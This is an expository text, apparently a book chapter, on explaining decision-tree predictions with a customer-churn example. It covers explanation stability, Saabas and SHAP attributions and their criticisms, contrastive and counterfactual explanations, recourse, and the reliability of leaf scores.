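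$$\delta(T_1,T_2,x) = \frac{\text{number of features in only one of } F(T_1,x) \text{ and } F(T_2,x)}{m},$$

where $m$ is the total number of features. If the phone company records only three features and replaces its calls-first tree with the tenure-first one, Ben's explanation loses calls and gains tenure, for a change of 2/3. Ana's only loses calls, for a change of 1/3.

A second version counts lower and upper bounds separately. The other two measure how far each bound has moved, in standard deviations of the feature. One averages the distances, and the other averages their squares. Both replace infinite bounds with the smallest and largest values in the data. Unlike the first two versions, they detect a change from "under 12 months" to "under 18 months".

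The new tree should then minimize

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{average change in explanation},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much stability matters. The average covers only the cases that the old tree predicted correctly, since there is less reason to preserve the explanation of a mistake. A company could also choose the cases itself, for instance those where it has most confidence in the old rule.

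Suzuki modifies CART by giving every possible test a second score that measures how much closer it brings the new boxes to the old ones. This score is quick to calculate. For example, a test on tenure at 12 months changes only the upper bound for customers below the threshold and only the lower bound for those above it. If new data made 13 months slightly better for prediction, the algorithm might still keep 12. Pruning uses the same combined objective, so it does not simply remove the parts of the tree that preserve the old explanations.

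Suzuki tested the method on ten datasets, five with categories to predict and five with numbers. In each of 100 trials per dataset, CART built an old tree from 500 cases, and then CART and the modified algorithm each built a new tree from those 500 and 500 more. With a small $\lambda$, the modified algorithm improved the predictions about as much as CART did while changing the explanations less. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the changes further, but the new tree gained less accuracy from the new data. The modified algorithm took at most about twice as long to train as CART.

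The versions based on distances worked best. They also reduced the number of features that entered or left the explanations and made the new tree more likely to repeat the old tree's correct predictions. The version that only counts features did this less often, probably because it scores every threshold on a feature the same and so does nothing to keep the threshold in place.

In one example, a spam filter, the average squared change was 4.17 with CART and 2.35 with the modified algorithm. Suzuki also tried two methods that extend an existing tree as data arrive instead of building a new one. With these methods it was much larger, at 13.23 and 18.83, because most of the added branches used features that the old tree had not tested.

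The results were weaker when the old and new data shared no cases. On two of the ten datasets, the method then generally failed to balance accuracy and stability well, though some settings helped. Suzuki also notes that when customers' behavior really changes, it is unclear whose explanations a company should preserve. In a preliminary test on electricity prices, with updates every one, two or four weeks, the modified algorithm kept explanations steadier than CART did, with similar error rates.

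The measures compare paths rather than sufficient reasons, so they can penalize harmless changes. For example, Ana's change of 1/3 comes entirely from losing a condition that her label never needed. Stability also doesn't make an explanation less arbitrary. The method would tend to keep calls on Ben's path if the company had started with the calls-first tree, and tenure if it had started with the tenure-first tree. Suzuki has not yet tested whether the people who use these explanations benefit from the added stability.

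## Scoring each feature along the path

A path lists conditions without showing how much each one matters, so a manager about to phone Ana can't tell from her path whether to discuss her contract or her short time with the company. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number. The average customer's score is 27% and Ana's is 60%, so these methods divide the difference of 33 percentage points among her contract, calls and tenure.

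### Crediting each test with the change it brings

The simplest method calculates, at each point on the path, the share of past customers reaching that point who left the company. It credits each change in that share to the feature just tested.

| Ana's position | Share who left | Change in points | Feature credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 27% | | |
| Month-to-month | 44% | +17 | contract |
| Under 4 calls | 35% | −9 | calls |
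| Under 12 months | 60% | +25 | tenure |

The changes must add up to 33, because each step starts where the last one ended. If a path tests a feature twice, the method adds the two changes. The minus sign shows that Ana's few support calls lowered her score, even though the sentence version of her path listed them as a reason for leaving.

In *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) worked this out for forests that predict categories, extending a technique that Kuz'min and colleagues had used for forests that predict numbers. Ando Saabas reached the same idea independently and described it in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?*, so researchers often call the results Saabas values. His Python package, treeinterpreter, splits each prediction of a scikit-learn tree or forest into a starting value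 and one contribution per feature, according to its PyPI page.

The method is most useful for forests, where a customer has hundreds of paths but gets only one number per feature, the average over the trees. Palczewska and colleagues point out that the starting value and contributions may not add up to the prediction when the trees vote. If a tree puts Ana in a leaf with a score of 60%, it casts a whole vote for "leaves", but its starting value and her contributions add up to only 60%. The sum matches the vote only if each leaf contains training cases of a single class.

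Saabas compares the result to a linear regression, with the difference that a feature's contribution depends on the customer's other features. Ana and Ben both have 5 months' tenure, but tenure adds 25 points for Ana and nothing for Ben, whose path ends before the tenure test. One reader of the post was puzzled that, for two homes differing only in living area, the number of rooms lowered one predicted price by 96 and the other by 44. Saabas replied that changing one feature near the root can send a case into a branch with completely different tests.

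### Averaging over every order

Path differences depend on the order in which the tree tests the features. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, remove this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. To compute them for Ana, a program needs the score she would get if only some of her features were known.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a rule for calculating a prediction when only some features are known. At a test on a known feature, the program follows Ana's branch. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way, much as C4.5 does with missing values. If only Ana's calls are known, half the weight goes to the annual leaf at 10% and half goes to the tenure test, where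 the two leaves average 35%, so the result is 22.5%.

| Known features | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 44 | 27% |
| Contract | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 35 | 44% |
| Calls | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 35 | 22.5% |
| Tenure | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 64 | 37% |
| Contract and calls | 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 20 | 35% |
| Contract and tenure | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 | 64% |
| Calls and tenure | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 | 35% |
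| All three | Ana's leaf | 60% |

Three features can become known in six orders. In each order, every feature gets credit for the change in expected score when it becomes known.

| Order | Contract | Calls | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, calls, tenure | +17 | −9 | +25 |
| Contract, tenure, calls | +17 | −4 | +20 |
| Calls, contract, tenure | +12.5 | −4.5 | +25 |
| Calls, tenure, contract | +25 | −4.5 | +12.5 |
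| Tenure, contract, calls | +27 | −4 | +10 |
| Tenure, calls, contract | +25 | −2 | +10 |
| Average | +20.6 | −4.7 | +17.1 |

The top row is the path-difference method, which uses one of the six orders. Both methods divide the same 33 points, but path differences rank tenure first, while Shapley values rank the contract first. The manager would therefore open the phone call differently depending on which method the company used.

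In general, if $v(S)$ is the expected score when the features in $S$ are known and there are $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley values calculated from expected scores are called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values.

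The number of sets doubles with each feature, so a program could not list them all for a model with many features. Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP algorithm avoids listing them by moving down the tree once and tracking, for each possible set size, the proportion of sets that would reach each branch. Its running time is $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

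Researchers are still making it faster. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the fact that a leaf's weight is a product of one factor per feature on its path. For example, when Ana's contract and tenure are known, her leaf has weight 1 × 0.8 × 1, because 80% of month-to-month customers made few calls. This lets a program compute the average over all orders by numerical integration.

### A feature that matters more and gets less credit

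Lundberg and colleagues object to path differences because a feature's credit can fall when its effect on the model grows. They compare two small trees that compute a disease risk from fever and cough. Model A gives a risk of 80 to people with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10, with or without a fever. Model A tests fever first, while Model B tests cough first because cough matters more there. With equal numbers of people in each leaf, the credits for someone with both symptoms are as follows.

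| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 20 | 25 |
| This person's risk | 80 | 90 |
| Path differences | fever +20, cough +40 | fever +40, cough +25 |
| Shapley values | fever +30, cough +30 | fever +30, cough +35 |

Cough's path difference drops from 40 to 25 because cough is now at the top of the tree, where it gets less credit. For example, a tree might predict 100 when three features are all "yes" and 0 otherwise, with each feature independently "yes" half the time. Along the all-"yes" path, the expected prediction rises from 12.5 to 25, 50 and then 100, so the last test gets four times the credit of the first, although the features play identical roles. Shapley values give each feature 29.2. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, find this bias particularly troubling because a greedy algorithm tends to put the most important features near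 the root.

Their case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. Once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the contributions and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its credit does not fall.
- Missingness: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

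Path differences have the first and third but not the second. The flaw shrinks in big forests. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in an infinite forest of fully grown, totally random trees with yes-or-no features, since the paths then cover all the orders equally. The flaw does not shrink this way in a single tree like the phone company's.

They also studied how people naturally divide credit. In the 2018 study, 34 people saw Model A and divided the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. Most often, people split it equally. Some gave more to fever, and even fewer gave more to cough, as path differences do. The 2019 study asked 33 people about 12 predictions from four small models, and Shapley values matched the most popular answer for all 12. But all of these models treat fever and cough alike, so we learn little from the studies about how people would divide credit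 in Ana's case, where the features have different roles.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The theorem does not specify how to calculate $v$, and the two versions of TreeSHAP do it differently. The path-dependent version, used so far, averages using the training counts stored in the tree. The interventional version needs a background set of real customers. For each background customer, it keeps Ana's known values, copies the rest from that customer, and runs the tree. It then averages the results.

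The difference can be large. Suppose all 500 past customers with annual contracts had at least 12 months' tenure and had made fewer than 4 calls. When only Ana's contract is known, the path-dependent version gives 44%, the average among customers who actually had month-to-month contracts. The interventional version puts all 1,000 customers on a month-to-month contract. The 500 who already had one still average 44%, but the other 500 would land in the leaf for long-standing customers with few calls, where the prediction is 20%. The average over all 1,000 is 32%, so the contract looks much less important.

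| Method | Contract | Calls | Tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path differences | +17.0 | −9.0 | +25.0 | +33 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | +20.6 | −4.7 | +17.1 | +33 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | +15.0 | −3.2 | +21.2 | +33 |

Tenure ranks first again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated, as contract and tenure are here.

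Which version is better depends partly on what the numbers are for. The original justification for SHAP defines $v$ as a conditional expectation, the average score among people who share Ana's known values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is the wrong way to drop a feature and that the program should fill in the unknown values independently of the known ones, as the interventional version does. The argument is persuasive if the aim is to explain the model, because a true conditional expectation can give credit to a feature the tree never tests, such as the number of bills a customer has received, just because it is correlated with tenure.

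Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not have that problem, since untested features never enter its calculation. But it doesn't compute a true conditional expectation either. If all annual customers had long tenures, Ana's 5-month tenure would mean she was month-to-month, and the average score for customers with such short tenures would be 64%. The path-dependent version gives 37%, because at the root it still sends half the weight to the annual leaf.

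Path-dependent values can also differ between trees that give the same predictions but have different structures. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges this, but calls this version the most widely used in practice because it is so efficient. Suppose the company rebuilt its tree to test tenure before calls, while keeping every customer's score the same. Ana's path-dependent values would change by less than 0.1 points, since calls and tenure are nearly unrelated among month-to-month customers. Her path differences would change much more, from +25 to +20 for tenure and from −9 to −4 for calls. Interventional values would not change, although they would if the company chose a different background set.

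Each of these methods guarantees an exact sum under a particular averaging rule, so a company that reports the contributions should also report the rule. The contributions do not show the effect of changing a feature. Tenure contributes 17.1 points to Ana's path-dependent explanation, but a tenure of 12 months or more would lower her score by 40 points. Calls contribute −4.7 points, but having at least 4 calls would raise her score by 20. The figures differ because the contributions average over situations in which her other features are unknown, while the effect of a change depends on the actual values of those features.

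### Credit for features that make no difference

The sharpest criticism of Shapley values comes from research on sufficient reasons, where a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, sometimes more than to relevant ones, and can give relevant features none.

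Ana's calls are a mild example. They affect her score, so −4.7 is reasonable as part of an explanation of the 60%, but they are irrelevant to her label, as the redundant condition on her path showed. If TreeSHAP explains the label instead, with "leaves" counted as 100 and "stays" as 0, the contributions are +36.5 for contract, −4.2 for calls and +42.7 for tenure. The contribution for calls is still negative because, when her tenure is unknown, knowing that she made few calls makes "leaves" less likely.

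Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a worse case, a tree with four yes-or-no features that behaves like an alarm. The alarm sounds when a switch is on and exactly one of three sensors has triggered. Suppose the switch is on and no sensor has triggered, so the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet when all combinations are equally likely, the switch gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, against −0.12 for each sensor. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defense that the plus sign correctly marks the switch as pushing toward an alarm, because the switch plays no part in producing the silence or ending it.

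They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. Across individual cases, this happened in about 10%, and an irrelevant feature came first in only about 0.2%. Most of these functions are also very different from a tree learned from customer records. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found a non-negligible number of them in two published decision trees.

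*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a striking example for comparing these scores with a path. A tree predicts 1 whenever feature A is "yes". If A is "no", it predicts 1.5 when feature B is "yes" and −0.5 when B is "no". A case with "yes" for both features gets a 1 after the test on A alone, and changing B would not change that prediction.

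With equal weights, the average prediction is 0.75. Learning A first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's gain and loss cancel, so its Shapley value is zero, and B gets the whole difference of 0.25. Path differences instead give the whole 0.25 to A, because A is the only feature on the path and so decided the prediction.

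### Replies and corrected scores

Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something different from relevance. *Null importance* (2026), which separates several meanings of "irrelevant", points out that, for scores that measure a model's prediction error, a feature can add nothing when all the others are available and still help when some are missing. Shapley values average over both situations, so by that standard the switch deserves some credit. Missingness guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features.

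This justifies the mathematics better than it justifies the way people use the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early claim by supporters that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Most people would take "no influence" to mean that changing the feature makes no difference in the case at hand, and in that sense the claim is false. A manager who assumes that the top-ranked feature decided Ana's label could therefore be wrong.

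In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". The group's later paper, *The Explanation Game* (2025), attributes the failures solely to the choice of $v$ and keeps Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe the resulting corrected SHAP scores, which replace the expected score with a test of sufficiency. The new $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ fix the label and 0 if they do not, so in each ordering of the features, the credit goes to the feature that completes a sufficient reason.

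| Corrected scores for the label | Contract | Calls | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Ana's calls, which are irrelevant, now get no credit. Ben's contract gets the most credit because both of his minimal sufficient reasons include it, while calls and tenure can substitute for each other. Path differences, by contrast, give his tenure no credit.

The corrected scores always add up to 1, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the customer's score, or by how much. They can also be harder to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that computing them exactly is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time. This hardly matters with three features.

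Corrected scores, like sufficient reasons, depend on the cut-off. If the company explained Ana's exact score, which needs all three features, each feature would get a third of the credit. With a cut-off of 70%, her few calls alone guarantee "stays", so calls would get all the credit.

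## What would have changed the prediction

Ben's path has two conditions, a month-to-month contract and at least 4 support calls. If he had made 1 call instead of 6, his record would have been identical to Ana's. His score would have fallen from 80% to 60%, but his label would still have been "leaves". The path explains why Ben got his label, but it doesn't show what would have changed it, because the program reached a leaf before testing his tenure. So a manager who reads it might think that Ben would have got "stays" if he had called less often.

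A contrastive explanation answers the manager's question. It is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the label while all the others stay fixed. For a customer $x$, a set of features $S$ qualifies if

$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z,$$

and if no smaller set inside $S$ does. Only some of the new values have to work. Tenure is a contrastive explanation for Ana because 12 months would change her label, although 8 months would not. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), such explanations are valuable when the prediction is not the one a person expected.

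### Comparing a customer with every other leaf

In a tree, a program can find all the contrastive explanations by checking every leaf with a different label. For each leaf, it compares the customer's values with the conditions on the leaf's path and records the set of features that conflict. It then discards any set that contains another set.

| Customer | Leaf labeled "stays" | Features in conflict |
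|---|---|---|
| Ana | annual contract | contract |
| Ana | month-to-month, under 4 calls, 12 months or more | tenure |
| Ben | annual contract | contract |
| Ben | month-to-month, under 4 calls, 12 months or more | calls and tenure |

A change to either her contract or her tenure could change Ana's label. Ben's could change if his contract changed, or if his calls and tenure both changed. Fewer calls alone would move him to Ana's leaf, which has the same label, and a longer tenure alone would leave him in his current leaf.

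Discarding the larger sets doesn't change the result here, but it does for a customer with an annual contract, 6 calls and 5 months' tenure, whose prediction is "stays". This customer conflicts with Ben's leaf only on contract, and with Ana's leaf on both contract and calls. Changing the contract alone would change the prediction, so the program drops the set that contains both contract and calls.

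*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method lists every contrastive explanation in polynomial time. To reach a particular leaf, a customer needs to change exactly the features that conflict with its path. Each other leaf therefore contributes at most one explanation, so a tree with 1,000 leaves gives any customer at most 999. There can be far more sufficient reasons. In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's tree with 20 pairs of features, the case with more than a million minimal sufficient reasons has only 21 contrastive explanations.

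The program has to compare the leaves with Ben's whole record, not just his path. Izza and colleagues also define a version for paths, which ignores any feature the path does not test. Ben's path does not test tenure, so this version would report only calls. That result is correct for customers on the same path who have been with the company for at least 12 months, but not for Ben.

Glass-Box, a conversational system described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), has a similar problem. It searches for leaves that need few changes by measuring the distance between two paths, but a feature tested on only one path adds nothing to that distance. It therefore counts one change between Ben's leaf and the leaf for long-standing month-to-month customers, although Ben would need two. The measure can still give a short distance between leaves that are far apart in the tree. For example, Ana's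 leaf and the annual leaf separate at the root, but she could move from one to the other by changing only her contract.

Unlike Ben's path, his contrastive explanations do not depend on the order of the tests. Their definition refers only to labels, so the tenure-first tree gives the same two sets.

### The link with sufficient reasons

The lists of conflicting features are like the ones used earlier to find Ana's minimal sufficient reason, except that they draw on the customer's whole record. After the program drops every list that contains another, the remaining lists are the contrastive explanations, and their minimal hitting sets are the customer's minimal sufficient reasons. The minimal hitting sets of those reasons are, in turn, the contrastive explanations. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relationship for classifiers in general, building on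 Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

| Customer | Contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | contract; tenure | contract and tenure |
| Ben | contract; calls and tenure | contract and calls; contract and tenure |
| Annual, 1 call, 24 months | contract and calls; contract and tenure | contract; calls and tenure |

The last row is Ben's row with the columns swapped. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* gives a less regular example, in which a case with four features has three contrastive explanations: feature 4, features 1 and 2, and features 1 and 3. A sufficient reason must include feature 4 and either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3.

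A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. This means a company can go through the leaves once to check whether a feature is relevant to a label, in the sense used by critics of Shapley values. Ana's calls, for example, appear in none of her contrastive explanations.

The link also shows why the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find. It is easy to list the contrastive explanations and pick the smallest of them, but hard to choose the fewest features that include at least one from each explanation.

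### From features to concrete values

Ben's second contrastive explanation consists of calls and tenure, but it does not specify how many calls or months. A counterfactual explanation does: "If Ben had made 3 calls and been a customer for 12 months, the model would have predicted that he would stay." Wachter and colleagues brought this idea into research on explaining models in 2017. They proposed searching for the record closest to the customer's own that gets the desired output. In the form that State and colleagues give, the search minimizes

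$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x'$ is the altered record, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a distance. The weight $\lambda$ becomes as large as necessary to bring the output close to $y'$.

Most programs for such problems change the record in small steps, following the slope of the model's output. A tree's output has no slope to follow because it changes only in jumps. Ana's score, for example, would stay the same until her tenure reached 12 months.

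Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, solve the problem exactly by using the leaves. Their program finds the closest record inside each leaf with the desired label, then picks the closest of those. When every test uses a single feature, the closest record inside a leaf's box, with bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$, has the values

$$x'_j = \text{median}(x_j,\, l_j,\, u_j).$$

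A value within the bounds stays the same, and any other value moves to the nearer bound. In the leaf for long-standing month-to-month customers, the bounds are 0 to 3 calls and at least 12 months, so Ben's 6 calls become 3 and his 5 months become 12. In the annual leaf, only his contract changes. The program can also return the best record from every suitable leaf, in order of distance, to give the customer several options.

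On CART trees for six datasets, the method took at most 140 milliseconds per case on average. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared it with Feature Tweaking, an earlier method by Tolomei and colleagues that was supposed to be optimal for a single tree. On two datasets, Feature Tweaking reached the desired label in only 28% and 22% of cases. It handles only numbers, so the researchers had to round its results for categories such as occupation, which may explain some of the failures. On the other four datasets, it always reached the desired label, but its changes were larger than necessary. On breast cancer data, the average distance was 0.36, against 0.13 for the exact method.

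### How the choice of distance changes the advice

The nearest record depends on how the company measures distance. Suppose it measures each change in standard deviations, which are 20 months for tenure and 1.7 for calls. Half of the past customers had annual contracts, so contract, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and switching contracts counts as 2 standard deviations.

| Distance | Ana: annual contract | Ana: 7 more months | Ben: annual contract | Ben: 3 fewer calls and 7 more months |
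|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of changes, original units | 1 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Sum of changes, standard deviations | 2.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Sum of squared changes, standard deviations | 4.00 | 0.12 | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| Largest single change, standard deviations | 2.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

The advice for Ana is to change her contract if distance is measured in the original units, and to wait seven months if it is measured in standard deviations. The advice for Ben is to change his contract under the first three distances, and to make fewer calls and stay longer under the last two. If the company only counts how many features change, the closest counterfactual is the smallest contrastive explanation, as Bassan and colleagues note.

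Within a leaf, the median is closest by both the sum of changes and the sum of squares. But which leaf is closest can depend on the measure, as it does in Ben's case. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state that the two measures always lead to the same answer in trees like this one, but this is true only within a leaf.

None of these distances measures the cost of making a change. Seven months counts as a small change only because customers' tenures vary widely. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada recommend weighting each feature by the perceived cost of changing it as well as by its range. For example, a company could base the contract's weight on the discount it would have to offer.

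### Changes that nobody can make

The closest record can also be absurd. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe a 25-year-old machine operator whom a tree classified as earning less than $50,000 a year. (The tree's tests add features together, so finding the closest record takes a standard optimization solver instead of the median.) The closest record on the other side had a different race, Peru as the native country and a capital loss of 1. With race, sex and country fixed, the closest record had a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and a work week of 39 hours instead of 40. When the researchers also fixed education, marital status and family relationship, it had a job in the armed forces and slightly different capital gains and losses.

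Researchers who study recourse try to recommend actions that a person can take to reverse a decision, which requires constraints on the search. Some features cannot change, and others can change in only one direction. Tenure can only grow, one month at a time. If the phone company counts all the calls a customer has ever made, Ben's 6 calls cannot become 3, and a new contract is his only option. If it counts only recent calls, his count could fall. Other features change only as a result of something else. Without a constraint linking tenure to the number of bills, a program might propose changes that give a customer 12 months of tenure but only 5 monthly bills.

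Even a possible change may be of little use. The company could wait until Ana has 12 months' tenure, but by then it would know whether she had left.

A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real customers. Suppose again that the company sells annual contracts only to people who have been customers for at least a year. Changing only Ana's contract would then produce a record that no customer has. The tree would score this record at 10%, but that score would come entirely from people with longer tenures. If the company rules out such records, tenure becomes Ana's only contrastive explanation, just as it became her only minimal sufficient reason earlier.

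The simplest way to ensure plausibility is to search only among real customers' records, but there may be no suitable record. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tried this on a letter-recognition dataset with 62% of the features fixed, none of the searches succeeded, while the exact method always found an answer.

The problem is harder for forests, where the time needed for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, therefore search only the regions that contain actual data. This is much faster and favors realistic records, but it may miss the closest counterfactual. The method in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) instead looks for the best counterfactual and constrains the search to plausible records and possible actions.

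An exact answer also lies at the edge of a leaf. Twelve months is just enough for Ana, and a new tree with a threshold one month higher would again predict "leaves" for her. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest shrinking each box by a safety margin before searching, which might change the advice from 12 months to 14.

### Asking questions with conditions attached

REASONX, the tool by State and colleagues that also handles incomplete records, lets users specify such constraints themselves. It translates both the paths and the user's constraints into linear inequalities. It then combines them, discards the contradictory combinations and returns the rest.

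Suppose the manager asks how Ben could get "stays" without changing his contract. An altered version of his record must reach a leaf labeled "stays", keep the month-to-month contract and have at least as long a tenure as Ben's. The contract condition rules out the annual leaf, so the altered record must have at most 3 calls and at least 12 months' tenure. Many records fit this rule, so the manager can also ask for the one closest to Ben's, measured by the sum of the changes or by the largest single change. If the manager adds that the number of calls cannot fall, no permitted change would give Ben the label "stays".

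Users can also require a minimum level of confidence. Both of Ana's options lead to "stays", but 90% of past customers in the annual-contract leaf stayed, compared with 80% in the other. If the manager asks for at least 85%, only the annual contract qualifies.

REASONX can also combine several trees, which helps when a company has many good ones to choose from. Of the four similar trees described earlier, one tests only contract and calls. Reducing Ben's calls to 3 would be enough to change his label in that tree, but not in the other three. If the manager asked for a change that works in all four, the answer would be an annual contract, or at most 3 calls together with at least 12 months' tenure. State and colleagues make clear that such a change is not guaranteed to work in future trees that the user has not supplied.

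State and colleagues tested REASONX with CART trees, using worked examples and a quantitative comparison with other tools. In a separate comparison of capabilities with 16 other methods, REASONX is the only one that accepts incompletely specified records for contrastive examples and works across several models. This comparison does not measure how useful the tools' answers are. In the experiments with trees that imitate another model near one case, the researchers varied only continuous features, so the resulting explanations assume that categories cannot change. With the same setup, the phone company would not learn that a new contract could change Ana's label.

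In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) present another language for such questions. Users can ask for contrastive explanations or for the smallest number of features that must change, and a program can answer any given yes-or-no query with a fixed number of calls to a logic solver. The language covers only models with yes-or-no features, so the phone company would have to replace Ben's number of calls with a feature such as "at least 4 calls". An answer could then not distinguish a customer who is one call over the limit from one who is ten over.

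### What a counterfactual guarantees

A counterfactual for a tree has the same kind of guarantee as a path. The altered record meets every condition on the path to another leaf, so the tree will give it that leaf's label. If Ana's contract were annual, and the tree and her other features stayed the same, her label would be "stays". The guarantee does not cover whether switching to an annual contract would make Ana less likely to leave.

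Both conditions can fail while Ana waits. If she makes 3 more calls during the seven months, she will be in Ben's leaf when she reaches 12 months, and the tree will still predict "leaves". The company might also retrain its tree before then. State and colleagues cite Ferrario and Loi's term "unfortunate counterfactual events" for advice that a new model invalidates.

The guarantee can also help people manipulate the prediction. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example, a small change designed to make a model give the wrong answer. The tree predicts "stays" for a month-to-month customer with 1 support call and 24 months' tenure, but 3 more calls would change the prediction to "leaves". If the company offers discounts to customers it expects to lose, that customer could get one by making those calls.

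## What the path says about the customer's real situation

A path guarantees only what the tree predicts, and that prediction can be wrong about the customer. Everyone on Ana's path gets the label "leaves", but of the 150 past customers who followed it, 90 left and 60 stayed, so the label was wrong for 40% of them.

Real predictions about individual customers are often much weaker than this. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament of models that predict churn. On average, the tenth of customers with the highest predicted risk were about twice as likely to leave as other customers. But only about 2% of all customers left, so roughly 96% of that top tenth stayed.

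### How precise the 60% is

Ana's score is itself an estimate. If the 150 past customers are a random sample of everyone who meets her three conditions, the standard error of their share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{150}} = 0.04.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 68%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so by this calculation "leaves" is the better label for the group.

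A leaf with 5 past customers, 3 of whom left, also has a score of 60%. Wilson's method, which suits small groups, gives it an interval from about 23% to 88%. Readers can easily see this difference if the display prints "90 of 150" or "3 of 5", but not if it shows only the score.

The interval describes Ana's group rather than Ana herself. If her leaf held a million past customers, the company could know the share to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the label would still be wrong for about 4 in 10 of them. The calculation also assumes that customers still behave as they did when the company collected its records. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (Mismar, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) lists new prices, new plans and competitors' campaigns among the changes that can make a phone company's training data out of date.

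### Why shares from the training data are too extreme

The formula for the interval assumes that someone defined the group before looking at who left. But CART looked at who left to find groups with unusually high or low shares of leavers, then reported those same shares as scores.

The effect can be large even when no feature predicts the outcome. Of the 400 month-to-month customers with few calls, 35% left. Suppose the company has 20 yes-or-no features unrelated to whether customers leave, each true of 150 of these customers. CART would pick the feature that happened to separate the outcomes best. Among the 150 customers with that feature, the share who left would typically be 6 or 7 points above or below 35% by chance. The tenure test moved the share by 25 points, which is too much for this kind of chance alone, but part of the difference may still be chance.

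Other ways of choosing groups have the same problem. *Interpretable Social Network Churn Prediction via Ergodic Markov Chains* (2026) sorts social networks into five risk tiers. Churn over five months rises from 0.3% in the lowest tier to 54.3% in the highest. The researchers set the tier boundaries using their own study data, and they warn that the rates do not show that the underlying score is a reliable probability.

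Cross-validation helps the company choose the size of its tree, but it does not correct the scores, because the shares in the final leaves still come from the training data. The direct remedy is to choose the tests using one sample of customers and calculate the shares in the leaves using another. Athey and Imbens, in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015), call this "honest" estimation. They call the usual CART procedure, which uses the same sample for both, "adaptive".

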